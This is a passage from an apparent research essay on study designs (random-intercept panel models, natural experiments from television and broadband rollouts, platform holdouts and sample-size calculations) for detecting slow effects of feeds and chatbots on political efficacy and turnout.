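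*Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations* (Usami, 2022) cites a review of 270 articles in which more than 90% of the models for two-way relations were cross-lagged panel models. But *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* (Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman, 2015) showed that these models can lead to wrong conclusions about whether an effect exists, which direction is stronger and even whether the effect is positive or negative. This happens when people have lasting differences that one earlier answer doesn't fully capture.

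In an invented example where the feed has no effect on anyone, half of a large group are heavy users, who usually spend three hours a day on their feeds and usually score 4 out of 10 for efficacy. The other half are light users, who usually spend one hour and score 6. At each survey, a coin toss puts each person's score one point above or below its usual level, and a separate toss puts their daily use one hour above or below its usual level.

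Now consider everyone who scores 5 in the first survey. The heavy users among them are having a good day and will average 4 next time, while the light users are having a bad day and will average 6. The cross-lagged model compares people with the same earlier score, so this gap looks like an effect of the feed. Fitted to the whole group, the model gives:

next score = 4 + ⅓ × (last score) − ⅓ × (last hours)

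Each extra hour on the feed appears to cost a third of a point, although the true effect is zero.

### Separating lasting differences from change

Hamaker and colleagues proposed the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model to deal with this. It first splits each answer into three parts:

*x*<sub>t</sub> = *μ*<sub>x,t</sub> + *I*<sub>x</sub> + *u*<sub>t</sub>

*y*<sub>t</sub> = *μ*<sub>y,t</sub> + *I*<sub>y</sub> + *v*<sub>t</sub>

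The average for the whole group at that survey is *μ*. The random intercept, *I*, is how far a person usually is above or below that average. What remains, *u* or *v*, is how far the person is from their own usual level on this occasion. The model then applies the cross-lagged equations only to these remainders:

*v*<sub>t</sub> = *β*<sub>y</sub>*v*<sub>t−1</sub> + *γ*<sub>y</sub>*u*<sub>t−1</sub> + *e*<sub>y,t</sub>

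*u*<sub>t</sub> = *β*<sub>x</sub>*u*<sub>t−1</sub> + *γ*<sub>x</sub>*v*<sub>t−1</sub> + *e*<sub>x,t</sub>

The test is now whether people score lower than usual after using their feed more than usual. In the example, the remainders are coin tosses. An extra hour in the first survey does not predict the toss for efficacy in the second, so *γ*<sub>y</sub> is correctly zero.

This model needs at least three surveys. Two surveys that measure two variables provide 10 variances and covariances, but the model has 13 unknowns to estimate. With a third survey, there are 21 variances and covariances and 20 unknowns, which is just enough. Many panels on political media include only two surveys, so researchers cannot fit this model to their data.

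The problem is common in real data. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* took random pairs of variables with correlations between 0.20 and 0.70 from a large long-running study. The older model produced significant "effects" in 98% of the pairs, and the median effect was larger than the median in published research. Models that allowed for lasting differences produced fewer significant effects. Using simulations in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, Lucas (2023) found that the older model can also underestimate real effects.

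*Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model*, a reply to Lucas, argues that controlling for measured causes is often a reasonable alternative to this remedy. In the example, a researcher who knew which people were heavy users by habit could control for that and get the right answer with the older model. With feeds, however, it is difficult to know what to measure.

### How the newer model can miss a slow effect

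Hamaker (2023), in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*, reports another objection from defenders of the older model, who point out that many psychological theories concern longer-lasting differences. The concern about feeds is one such theory. Suppose that ten years of clips convinced Ana, the invented bus driver, that the council ignores residents. If she joins a panel now, her efficacy will be low at every survey, and the model will treat this as part of who she is. The random intercept removes whatever made Ana different from other people before the panel began, including any damage from her feed.

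A decline that everyone shares also doesn't show up in *γ*<sub>y</sub>. If feeds lower every participant's efficacy by 0.02 SD a month, the group average *μ* falls but nobody moves relative to it, so both models would give a *γ*<sub>y</sub> of zero. The researchers would see the averages fall but could not attribute the fall to feeds.

A third problem arises if heavy users decline steadily while light users do not. The newer model assumes that people's lasting differences are uncorrelated with their movements around their usual level, as Usami emphasizes. Here they would be correlated, because people who always use their feeds heavily would drift downward. And if each person's use hardly varies between surveys, the data contain little information about the effect of heavier use.

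The newer model is more useful for a person whose habits change. If someone permanently increases their feed use by one unit, and efficacy has no effect on feed use, their efficacy will eventually change by *γ*<sub>y</sub> / (1 − *β*<sub>y</sub>). With a *γ*<sub>y</sub> of −0.02 SD and a *β*<sub>y</sub> of 0.8, efficacy eventually falls by 0.10 SD, five times the fall over one interval. The same *β*<sub>y</sub> also determines the rate of recovery. Someone who stopped the extra use would regain a fifth of the remaining loss by each survey. The pooled studies of attack ads could not supply this rate. But with any *β*<sub>y</sub> below 1, people always return toward their usual level, so the formula cannot describe a loss that remains permanent after the extra use stops.

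### Dirty campaigns and targeted ads

The panels closest to the dispute over attack ads measure how people perceive a campaign. In *How Partisanship Matters*, Reiter and Matthes (2022) surveyed 634 Germans about eight weeks before the 2021 federal election and again in the two weeks before it. Participants rated whether their favorite and least favorite parties engaged in what the study calls dirty campaigning, which means being disrespectful to others or using deceitful techniques such as illegal campaign funding.

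Seeing more dirty campaigning from either party did not significantly predict later distrust in politicians or trust in democracy. For the least favorite party, the published figures imply that someone who saw 1 SD more of it would have between about 0.02 SD less and 0.07 SD more distrust at the second survey. That range excludes a large effect over those weeks but not a slow one, because a rise of 0.02 SD a month would have produced only about 0.03 SD between the surveys.

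Distrust and the belief that dirty campaigning harms democracy predicted each other. A one-point difference in either, on a seven-point scale, predicted a 0.09-point difference in the other at the next survey. People seem to have adjusted their standards to fit their party. Those who saw their least favorite party as dirty later considered dirty campaigning more harmful, and those who saw their favorite party as dirty later considered it less harmful.

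*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2022), an Austrian study, found that perceived dirty campaigning and distrust in politicians predicted each other directly, while perceived civil criticism was unrelated to distrust. In Germany, people who noticed more civil criticism were slightly less distrustful later, though the researchers had included this measure only as a control. Both results fit Kahn and Kenney's distinction between legitimate criticism and mudslinging better than the idea that all negativity does harm.

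The German study may have found no direct link because it controlled for perceived harm to democracy, which could be a step between dirty campaigning and distrust. Reiter and Matthes had only two waves of data, so they could not test this or separate lasting differences between people from change within them. The older model tends to produce false effects, which is a reason to give the German null result more weight than the Austrian positive one.

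Another Austrian panel questioned 524 people twice before the 2019 national election about microtargeting, in which parties use personal data to tailor their ads. For each additional SD of perceived targeting, people's trust in democracy at the second survey was 0.105 SD lower than their first answers would predict, and their political interest was 0.058 SD higher. Neither trust nor interest predicted later perceptions of targeting.

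Average trust went from 4.28 to 4.29 on a seven-point scale, and average interest from 4.55 to 4.50, so these results do not mean that the public lost trust and gained interest. They concern differences between people who noticed more targeting and people who noticed less. Lasting differences like those in the invented example could easily produce coefficients this small. If the effects are real, one strengthens civic agency and the other weakens it, because someone can follow a campaign more closely while thinking less of the system that decides it.

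None of these surveys measured exposure itself. Austrian parties must disclose microtargeting on each ad, which helps people recognize it, but respondents could still report only what they noticed. The two-way link with distrust also suggests that people who already distrust politicians notice more dirty campaigning, or describe more of what they notice as dirty. Records of what appeared on people's screens would avoid this reliance on self-reports, but they cannot show what people paid attention to.

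### Digital media and participation over time

Far more panels have studied participation. Oser and Boulianne (2020), in *Reinforcement effects between digital media use and political participation*, collected 279 estimates from 38 of them. They found stronger evidence that politically active people turn to digital media than that digital media make people active. In *Using digital media reinforces inequalities in political participation* (2020), they warn that boosting people who are already active could widen the gap between them and everyone else.

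Oser (2019) reports in *Analyzing repeated-wave panel data to identify causal direction* that the panels had more than 70,000 respondents in total, but that the meta-analysis used vote counting, which counts how often studies find a positive and significant result instead of averaging the size of the effects. This method counts a small effect in a huge survey as a success but may not count a large effect in a small survey, so it shows little about how much anyone's participation changed.

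Oser and Boulianne also found that studies with longer intervals, especially those over six months, more often had positive and significant results. A slow effect could produce this pattern, but so could lasting differences between people. Suppose digital media use and participation correlate at 0.3, both within and between surveys, only because some people are more interested in politics. If participation correlates with itself at 0.8 over a month, the cross-lagged model gives a false effect of 0.3 × (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.3²), or about 0.07. If that correlation drops to 0.6 over a year, the false effect rises to 0.13. Over the longer interval, a person's earlier answer is a worse guide to their usual level of participation, so media use predicts more of their later answer.

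In an earlier meta-analysis, Boulianne found that panel studies were less likely than one-off surveys to report a positive and significant link between social media and participation. One would expect this if part of the link in one-off surveys comes from people who were already active before they opened an account.

The surveys in the 2020 meta-analysis ended in 2017, so they cover email, campaign websites and earlier social networks, but not chatbots or today's video feeds. Newer studies of AI have mostly used two waves to follow up an experiment. For example, *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI-written articles and chatbot conversations could protect people against false rumors and improve trust in elections. Like the Meta trials, it did not focus on political efficacy.

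*Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government Mediated through a GenAI Tool* (2026) comes closer to a panel survey. It asked people about civic engagement, had them use a tool called VoicesView for a suggested 10 to 15 minutes or more, and repeated the questions two days later. The comparison covers 72 people. If their answers correlated at 0.7 between surveys, the margin of error for the average change would be about 0.18 SD. The study therefore provides some evidence about first reactions to a civic tool, but detecting a slow effect would require far more people and a much longer follow-up. Wan's research on Google Discover, which followed about 190 users' clicks, is closer to a panel study of an algorithmic feed.

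### Dropout, repeated interviews and timing

About a third of the Germans in Reiter and Matthes's study dropped out after the first wave, and the microtargeting panel lost about half of its participants in less than two months. People who are giving up on politics may be the first to stop answering questions about it, which would remove the participants who are most important to follow.

Suppose a feed lowers efficacy by 0.5 SD in 200 of 1,000 people and leaves the others unaffected, so the true average fall is 0.10 SD. At each later survey, 80% of the unaffected people still in the panel respond, but only half of the affected people do. By the third follow-up, about 410 unaffected and 25 affected people remain. The average fall among them is 0.03 SD, less than a third of the true figure.

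Researchers can check whether participants who stay resemble those who leave. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, 1,627 of 1,983 participants completed the second wave, and 69.2% of them trusted AI, compared with 69.6% of the full sample. Such checks cover only characteristics measured at the start, so they cannot detect whether people became discouraged afterward and left for that reason. Weighting the remaining participants has the same limitation.

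Interviews can also change the people being interviewed. If a survey asks Ana every few months whether she understands politics, she may start reading about the council so that she has something to say. Her efficacy might then hold steady because of the survey while her neighbors' efficacy declines. Someone who has answered questions about dirty campaigning may also notice more of it afterward. To estimate these effects, researchers can add new participants at each wave and compare them with people who have answered before. If both groups represent the same population, a difference between them that dropout doesn't explain probably comes from the earlier interviews.

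The right interval between surveys depends on how quickly an effect appears and fades. If a bad week on a feed lowers efficacy by 0.10 SD and half of the loss disappears each month, less than 0.002 SD remains after six months, so a twice-yearly survey would miss it. Weekly surveys would catch that drop but could miss a slow effect, because each week's change would be tiny next to the ordinary variation in people's answers. Researchers could look for both by running several closely spaced surveys each year for several years, but this would be expensive and would give participants many more chances to drop out.

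Even in a well-timed panel with no dropout, the effect of a changing outside cause can look like an effect of media. Suppose Ana loses her job in March. She immediately has more time for her feed, and over the summer, after months of unanswered letters to a public employment office, she concludes that officials don't care about people like her. Her feed use rises before her external efficacy falls, though the feed may not have caused the fall. The random-intercept model does not correct for this, because her unemployment is not a stable trait. *Identifying Unmeasured Confounders in Panel Causal Models* (2025) cites research finding that panel models of this type often overestimate causal effects. Leaving out changing causes can also distort estimates of the stable differences between people. *A note on the occurrence of the illusory between-person component* (2024) discusses a simulation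 in which this omission was enough to make such differences appear in the results.

Random assignment within a panel deals with this problem more directly. *Isolating the Effects of Electoral Participation on Political Efficacy and Political Trust* surveyed people before and after San Francisco's 2011 municipal election and encouraged a randomly chosen group to vote. This raised validated turnout by more than 33 percentage points, so the study could use the encouragement as an instrumental variable to estimate how voting affects efficacy. A similar panel could encourage a randomly chosen group to change their feeds and interview everyone for years afterward.

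## Media rollouts and platform changes studied over years

New media have sometimes reached similar places years apart because of a war, a mountain or the length of a telephone wire. Researchers can treat such a delay as a natural experiment if its cause is unrelated to the outcome they are studying. Studies of these delays cover years or decades, while most randomized trials of feeds last weeks or months.

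### Comparing early and late places

In an invented example, television reaches Alder just after the 1946 election and Birch just after the 1950 election. Turnout in both towns is falling by one percentage point per election for other reasons, and television lowers it by another half point per year.

| Election | Turnout in Alder | Turnout in Birch | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 60% | 52% | 8 |
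| 1946 | 59% | 51% | 8 |
| 1950 | 56% | 50% | 6 |
| 1954 | 53% | 47% | 6 |
| 1958 | 50% | 44% | 6 |

Between 1946 and 1950, turnout fell by three points in Alder and one point in Birch. The difference, two points over four years, is the estimated effect of television. The method compares only changes, so Alder's higher initial turnout doesn't affect the estimate.

The main assumption is that without television, turnout in Alder would have changed by the same amount as in Birch. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether turnout in the two towns changed by similar amounts before television arrived. Here the gap was eight points in both 1942 and 1946, which supports the assumption. Researchers also run placebo tests, for example by pretending that the medium arrived some years earlier and checking that they find no effect. These tests would not detect a factory closing in Alder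 in 1948, so a convincing study needs many towns.

The later rows help distinguish a slow effect from a sudden one. If television had caused a single two-point drop on arrival, the gap would have returned to eight points once Birch had television too. It stays at six because Alder started losing voters earlier and both towns now lose them at the same rate. Because the rates are equal, the gap cannot show how much both towns go on to lose.

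Comparing whole towns also captures some of the society-wide effects that trials on individuals miss, such as the closure of a local newspaper.

### Television and turnout in the United States

Gentzkow (2006), in *Television and Voter Turnout*, applied this design to about 3,000 American counties between 1940 and 1972. Commercial television began in 1941, but the war stopped station construction, and from 1948 to 1952 the regulator froze new licenses because neighboring stations interfered with each other. Some places therefore got television more than ten years after others. Large, rich cities usually got it first, but their signals also reached the countryside within about 100 miles. Newton County, Indiana, which had 27 people per square mile, was part of Chicago's television market. Gentzkow could compare rural counties like this one with similar counties farther from a big city.

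Each year of television lowered turnout by about 0.20 percentage points in off-year elections, when there is no presidential race (95% interval 0.10 to 0.29). In presidential years, the estimated drop was 0.07 points per year of television, which was not clearly different from zero. A loss of 0.20 points a year adds up to two points over a decade, but even a very large trial could easily miss it in the first year.

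Turnout in the first counties to get television fell relative to the last ones until about 1952, when the last ones began to get it. The gap then stopped growing but did not close, as in Alder and Birch. Gentzkow also divided the counties into thirds by population, income and four other characteristics and repeated the analysis within each third. All 18 estimates were negative, and 17 were statistically significant.

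How long the losses continued is much less certain. A lasting turnout gap between counties that got television earlier and later could mean that television kept lowering turnout everywhere, or that its effect faded but had been larger in the counties that got it first. Depending on the model, the yearly effect would have taken between six and 93 years to disappear. Gentzkow's preferred estimate is that television had lowered off-year turnout outside the South by 5.6 percentage points by 1970, about half of the decline since the 1950s, but other models give 4.1 or 9.5 points.

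The proposed explanation is that television displaced media that carried more political news. In the 1952 election survey, people in counties with television were about 11 points less likely to have read about the campaign in a newspaper and 28 points less likely to have heard about it on the radio. Voters there were also 34 points less likely to be able to name a House candidate they had voted for. These comparisons cover a single date, so they are weaker evidence than the turnout results. But they fit the larger effect on turnout in off-year elections, because newspapers covered local races and television mostly didn't.

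On this account, people stopped voting because they no longer heard much about the contest. They may not have felt less capable or less listened to. Campbell and colleagues first asked about efficacy in the same 1952 survey. Gentzkow analyzed its questions about media and candidates but not those about efficacy, so the study does not show whether television discouraged people as well as distracting them.

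### Entertainment television and Italian children

In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019) looked for effects that take much longer to appear. In the early 1980s the businessman Silvio Berlusconi built a private network, later called Mediaset, that showed soap operas, cartoons and quiz shows. It carried no news programs until 1991. By 1985 about half of Italians could get a good signal, and by 1990 nearly all could.

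Mediaset had taken over most of its early transmitters from small local stations more than a decade before Berlusconi entered politics. Mountains blocked the signal in some municipalities but not in others nearby. In the 2017 working paper, Durante and colleagues used engineering software to calculate each municipality's actual signal in 1985 and the signal it would have had on flat ground. They controlled for the flat-ground signal to isolate the differences due to terrain. They estimate that places reached before 1985 had about three more years of access on average than places reached later.

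People who were under ten in 1985 were less engaged as adults if they grew up with a stronger signal. For each additional standard deviation of signal strength, they were 12.8 percentage points less likely to be interested in politics (95% interval 4 to 22) and 10 points less likely to belong to any association (1 to 19). They also scored lower on numeracy and literacy tests as adults. Durante and colleagues suggest that light entertainment displaced reading and group activities at an age when abilities and habits form. People who were older in 1985 showed no clear loss of interest in politics.

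The surveys took place between 1994 and 2013, 9 to 28 years after the difference in signal, so this is the best evidence here that a medium can have a lasting effect on civic life. But the intervals around the estimates are wide, and the effects look surprisingly large for a few extra years of television. Neither outcome measures efficacy, although political interest and internal efficacy tend to be correlated.

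The same signal raised the vote share of Berlusconi's party by about 0.85 percentage points in 1994. The effect lasted through five elections before disappearing in 2013, though a shift in votes is not by itself a loss of civic agency.

Turnout did not fall in any of the six elections from 1994 to 2013. This is consistent with the survey results, because people who were children in 1985 were only a small part of the electorate. If they made up a tenth of it, a fall of two percentage points in their turnout would lower total turnout by 0.2 points. The results for every election up to 2008 do not rule out a fall of that size.

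### Broadband and an effect that reversed

The early internet seems to have lowered turnout too, at least in some places. Falck, Gold and Heblich (2014), in *E-lections*, compared German elections in 1995–1999 with those in 2004–2008, after high-speed internet had arrived over telephone lines. The technology worked poorly when the wire to the telephone exchange was longer than about 4.2 kilometers. West German planners had chosen the exchange sites in the 1960s, when the length of the wire made no difference to a phone call, so some small municipalities ended up beyond that distance by chance.

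In unlucky municipalities, the share of households that could get broadband was about 14 percentage points lower, and turnout fell by about half a percentage point less. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the estimated effect of going from no coverage to full coverage, a fall in turnout of 3.6 points (95% interval 1.6 to 5.5). A second comparison of West German municipalities gave a similar but less certain result. In a placebo test, living beyond the threshold did not predict changes in turnout in the 1990s, before broadband existed.

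Falck and colleagues detected no effect in East Germany, where they had to rely on a different technical accident. The estimate there had a wide interval, from about −7 to +9 points, so it provides almost no evidence about whether the East differed from the West.

Their explanation resembles Gentzkow's, except that this time television lost the audience. Broadband reduced television viewing but apparently not newspaper reading, and there were signs that people spent more time on entertainment. Turnout fell mainly in state and federal elections, which German television covered best. In the United States, television had reduced turnout most in the more local races, which newspapers covered best. Both results suggest that a new medium's effect on turnout depends as much on what it displaces as on what it shows. However, the German study includes only one election of each type after broadband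 arrived, so it cannot show whether the loss was still growing.

*Politics 2.0* (Campante, Durante and Sobbrio, 2018) also uses the layout of the old telephone network to study broadband, but in Italy and over a longer period, from 1996 to 2013. Until 2008, broadband substantially lowered turnout in parliamentary elections while encouraging other kinds of participation, including local protest groups that organized online. When those groups came together as the Five Star Movement, an anti-establishment party, the negative effect on turnout essentially reversed.

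Some Italians who didn't vote in the years up to 2008 may have had no party they wanted to vote for. They exercised their civic agency outside elections, then returned to voting when a new party appealed to them. A researcher who stopped in 2008 would have missed this return and might have concluded that the internet was steadily reducing Italians' willingness to take part. The effect may also have depended on where and when broadband arrived, since Poy and Schueller (2016), in *Internet and Voting in the Web 2.0 Era*, found that a local Italian broadband policy raised turnout in national elections.

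*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) followed the spread of 3G networks across 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. Approval of government fell as access grew, but only where the internet was uncensored. In Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist opposition parties gained them. Approval fell partly because 3G helped people learn about actual corruption, which raises the question of whether lost confidence is always harmful. Approval of a government is also different from external efficacy.

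### Three changes to Facebook's feed

A platform usually changes everyone's feed at about the same time, so researchers have no late town for comparison. They can instead forecast what would have happened without the change. For Alder, they would extend the decline between 1942 and 1946 to forecast turnout of 58% in 1950 and 57% in 1954. Actual turnout was two points lower in 1950 and four points lower in 1954, and they would attribute the shortfall to television. Unlike the comparison with Birch, this method can track a loss for as long as it continues. But if turnout had started to fall faster everywhere in 1947 for some other reason, they would wrongly attribute that to television too.

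*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) used a more elaborate version of this method, a Bayesian structural time-series model. The model estimates the trend and the weekly and yearly cycles in the data before a change, and how the data relate to other variables that the change should not affect. It then forecasts a range of values for the period afterward.

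The data came from 1,115 American users who shared lists of the public pages and groups they followed. The team sampled a tenth of these and collected 193 million posts published from 2012 to July 2023. An AI model classified each English or Spanish post as political or not. After weighting to match the population, about 18% of the posts available to users were political.

The table compares actual posts with the forecasts. The percentages are relative, so a rise of 15.5% would take a forecast share of 18% to about 20.8%.

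| Change to the feed | Political share after one year | Political share later | Number of political posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016: more from friends and family | No clear change | +9.1% after four years | +4.2% in the first year |
| January 2018: more posts that start conversations | +15.5% | +22.1% by the fourth year | Changed by less than 1% |
| Early 2021: less news and political content | No clear change | No clear change | Down by about 0.5% |

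The delayed rise after 2016 became significant only after two years, by which time the 2018 change had taken effect and may have contributed to it, so the rise may not be a slow effect of the earlier change. The periods also include presidential elections and the pandemic. The forecasts relied partly on the overall level of activity, which the feed changes could have altered. Zaman and colleagues acknowledge that the changes overlap and treat their results as evidence of direction, not as precise estimates.

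The bigger problem is that the data cover what pages and groups published, not what appeared in anyone's feed. When Facebook ranks a post lower, fewer people see it, but it still counts in this dataset. Zaman and colleagues conclude that the 2018 change filtered out nonpolitical posts, but their data can show only that nonpolitical posting fell relative to the forecast, by roughly 16% if the forecast share was 18%. Pages may have posted less because fewer people were seeing their posts. The small effect in 2021 also doesn't mean that users saw as much politics as before. The article itself cites research that found news became less visible on Facebook between 2021 and 2024.

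Even a perfect record of feeds would measure exposure, not civic agency. More political posts might help some users follow an election and put others off politics, but this study did not measure how users felt or whether they voted.

### Why AI is harder to study this way

ChatGPT reached people in most countries through connections they already had, so few towns had to wait for it as they would for a transmitter or a new telephone exchange. Many people started using it later than others, but mostly by choice, so they aren't a fair comparison group.

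A short delay also leaves little to measure. Suppose a chatbot lowered turnout by 0.2 percentage points a year, as American television did, and reached one town three months before another. The gap between the towns would level off at 0.05 points, even if each town eventually lost five points. Forecasts don't require a town that got the technology later, but they work best when a change happens abruptly on a known date. Chatbot use grew gradually, and companies constantly adjust their recommender systems, often without announcing it.

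AI systems also change in less time than the effects in these studies took to appear. The German broadband results come from a time when the web consisted of linked pages and social media did not yet matter much in German campaigns. In Italy, the effect of broadband reversed within a few years. Someone who has used a chatbot for three years has used several different systems under the same name. If the early systems discouraged civic participation and the later ones encouraged it, the average effect of a year's use would not match the effect of either group.

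Even if a rollout allowed a fair comparison between towns with and without chatbots, the comparison would miss any harm that reached every town through national politics. For example, if machine-written letters led a parliament to stop reading its mail, people in towns without chatbots would lose as much influence as people in towns with them.

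## Designing a study that could detect a slow effect

Researchers studying a feed or chatbot will usually have to create a fair comparison group by keeping randomly chosen people on a different version for a year or more. The number of people they need depends on how fast the effect builds up and how fast it fades.

### A model of accumulation

Suppose a feed lowers its users' external efficacy a little every week, and most of last week's loss carries over into this week:

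*E*<sub>t</sub> = *r* × *E*<sub>t−1</sub> + *b*

*E*<sub>t</sub> is the gap in efficacy after *t* weeks between people who use the feed and people who use an alternative. The retention rate, *r*, is the share of last week's gap that remains, and *b* is the weekly push. If the gap starts at zero, then

*E*<sub>t</sub> = *b* × (1 − *r*<sup>t</sup>) / (1 − *r*)

and it levels off at *b* / (1 − *r*).

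With invented values of *r* = 0.98 and *b* = −0.002 SD, the gap is about −0.011 SD after six weeks and −0.065 SD after a year, and it levels off at −0.10 SD. The one-year gap is larger than the average fall of 0.04 SD that Lau and colleagues found for negative campaigning.

The standard formula for the number of people in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

where *d* is the effect in SD. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. A six-week trial would need roughly 120,000 people per group, but a one-year trial would need only 3,700. The effect grows less than sixfold in that time, but the sample depends on its square.

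The table keeps the same weekly push and changes only the retention rate.

| Weekly retention rate | Effect at 6 weeks (SD) | People per group | Effect at 1 year (SD) | People per group | Long-run effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | −0.008 | 228,000 | −0.013 | 88,000 | −0.013 |
| 0.93 | −0.010 | 154,000 | −0.028 | 20,000 | −0.029 |
| 0.98 | −0.011 | 120,000 | −0.065 | 3,700 | −0.10 |
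| 1 (no recovery) | −0.012 | 109,000 | −0.104 | 1,500 | No limit |

All four feeds look about equally mild after six weeks, but after a year the worst has done nearly eight times as much damage as the mildest.

None of the studies described so far measured *r* for efficacy. The closest figures come from *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which collected the experience of experts from 15 online platforms. On social media, a change in ranking can take about a month to reach half its final effect on the number of daily users, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.85 in this model. In a long trial at the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of ads could more than double between two months and one year, which implies an *r* of at least about 0.93. These figures describe habits of use, and beliefs about government may fade at a different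 rate.

People may also grow resistant to a feed. If *r* is 0.98 but the weekly push shrinks by 5% each week, the effect peaks at −0.022 SD around week 30 and weakens to −0.019 SD by the end of the year. Detecting it would take about 32,000 people per group at the peak and 45,000 at the end, so waiting longer doesn't always help. Several surveys spread over the year are safer than a single one at the end.

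The model also cannot describe an effect that changes direction. Facebook once switched off some of its quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years. The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted consider such reversals rare. Their view has some support from 200 tests at Netflix, in which the two-week and two-month results led to the same decision 95% of the time. But two months is short for a slow effect, and the experts acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

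### Baseline surveys and dropout

Surveying people before the trial reduces the number of participants it needs. Researchers can use each person's first answer to predict the later one, then compare the groups on the difference between the actual and predicted answers. This multiplies the required sample by 1 − *ρ*², where *ρ* is the correlation between the two answers. External efficacy scores in the UK had a correlation of 0.68 between surveys about a month apart. If the correlation over a year is 0.6, the one-year trial needs 2,400 people per group instead of 3,700. With two surveys before the trial and two near its end, and a correlation of 0.6 between every pair, it needs about 1,300 per group.

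Dropout pushes the recruitment target back up. If 40% of participants leave, researchers must recruit 4,000 people per group to end up with 2,400. Dropout was far higher in the six-month browser trial by Stray and colleagues, where 17,095 people installed the extension and the last survey received 3,739 responses. At that rate, the one-year trial would need to recruit nearly 11,000 people per group.

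Recruiting more people doesn't remove bias, however. Suppose 62% of the comparison group answers the last survey but only 60% of the feed's users do, and the people who account for the difference have efficacy 1 SD lower than everyone else's. Their absence raises the feed group's average by about 0.03 SD, enough to hide half of the effect. Researchers could guard against this by choosing a random tenth of the people who stop responding, trying hard to reach them by phone or in person, and using the answers they get to represent the other dropouts.

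Voting records cover people who no longer answer surveys, but detecting an effect on turnout takes a much larger trial. If each SD drop in efficacy lowered turnout by ten percentage points, an assumption used here only for illustration, a drop of 0.065 SD would lower turnout by 0.65 points. With turnout near 60%, detecting that change would take about 89,000 people per group, or somewhat fewer if researchers adjust for past voting. A sensible design would therefore check voting records for everyone and survey a random subset.

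Long trials may also be cheaper. Suppose each participant costs $20 for six weeks and $100 for a year. The six-week trial would cost about $2.6 million for 130,000 people, even with a baseline survey and no dropout. The one-year trial would cost at most $800,000 for 8,000 recruits. Neither figure includes staff or software.

### Year-long holdouts

A holdout is a random group of users whom a company keeps off a feature that everyone else gets. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) uses a holdout that Facebook began in 2013, in which 0.5% of users see no ads in their main feed. Facebook randomly assigns each new user to either the holdout or the group that sees ads, using a calculation based on their user ID, and they stay in that group for as long as they use Facebook.

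In 2022, the team asked 53,083 of these users in 13 countries how much money they would want to give up Facebook for a month. The median was $31.95 for users without ads and $31.04 for users with them, and the difference was not significant. If the survey had also included an efficacy scale and the groups had been equal in size, it could have detected a difference of about 0.024 SD. That is small enough to reveal many slow effects, so adding a few questions to an existing holdout may be the cheapest useful study.

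Researchers would need to interpret the results carefully, because a difference in response rates can produce the bias described above. Among people who saw the invitation, 3.1% of the no-ads group completed the survey, compared with 2.4% of the group with ads. The invitation also appeared only to people who logged in. A new holdout should record contact details at the start so that researchers can reach people who have left the platform.

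Holdouts raise another problem when the product keeps changing. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes a trial in which Netflix kept a small share of members on an old version of its recommender system while everyone else received a series of improvements. That shows the combined effect of the improvements, but not which one mattered. To study civic agency, a platform could instead keep one difference between the groups constant for a year and update everything else in both. For instance, comments might not affect the ranking in one group's feed. Or one version of a chatbot might recommend a choice when users ask how to vote, while the other first asks what they care about.

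Companies usually run experiments for between three days and three months and estimate the long-run result from the early one. Sigerson and colleagues stress that these estimates need testing against real long-run trials. Researchers studying efficacy have hardly any such trials, so they cannot yet know how well a small change after a month predicts what happens over the following year. Statistical adjustment is also a poor substitute for random assignment. When other researchers tried to reproduce the results of a 21-month Pandora trial without using its randomization, methods that included panel models often gave biased estimates, some with the wrong sign.

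### Decisions to make before the trial

Researchers should state the smallest effect that would concern them before they see the results. Suppose they choose a fall of 0.05 SD after one year. With 3,700 people per group, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.046 SD, so an estimate of zero would rule out a fall of that size. Without a stated threshold, readers can disagree about whether a null result proves safety or the trial was too small.

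A threshold for the first year doesn't cover later effects. In the example with *r* = 0.98, the effect grows from 0.041 SD at six months to 0.065 SD at one year. If answers from those two surveys correlate at 0.6, detecting that growth takes about 21,500 people per group, nearly six times as many as detecting the one-year effect. A trial could therefore show that a feed does harm but not whether the harm is still increasing.

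The sample size needs to be calculated separately for each vulnerable group. If a tenth of participants belong to such a group, a trial with 3,700 people on each side has only 370 group members on each side and can detect only effects of about 0.21 SD or larger in that group. If the effect on the group is twice as large as on everyone else, the trial needs about 930 members on each side to detect it, so researchers would have to recruit more people from the group. They should also name the groups in advance, so that they don't single out chance results afterward. Earlier research suggests including young people and people who start with low internal efficacy.

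The trial should measure internal and external efficacy separately, alongside validated turnout, and record what people saw. Stray and colleagues logged 196 million items from participants' feeds and placed one survey question a week in the feeds. A similar weekly question about efficacy would demand little of participants and could show roughly when a change began. Exposure records can show whether the two feeds differed and whether people made up for a change by using other apps, if the records cover those apps and people's phones.

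Researchers can measure recovery by following both groups after the trial. Once both groups use the same feed, an *r* of 0.98 would leave about 59% of the gap after six months. But the feed may still show the groups different content. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a temporary campaign had lasting effects on engagement because the recommender system had learned from what users did during it. Researchers who stopped recording exposure on the last day of the trial could mistake a continuing difference in people's feeds for lasting damage.

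### Randomizing whole towns

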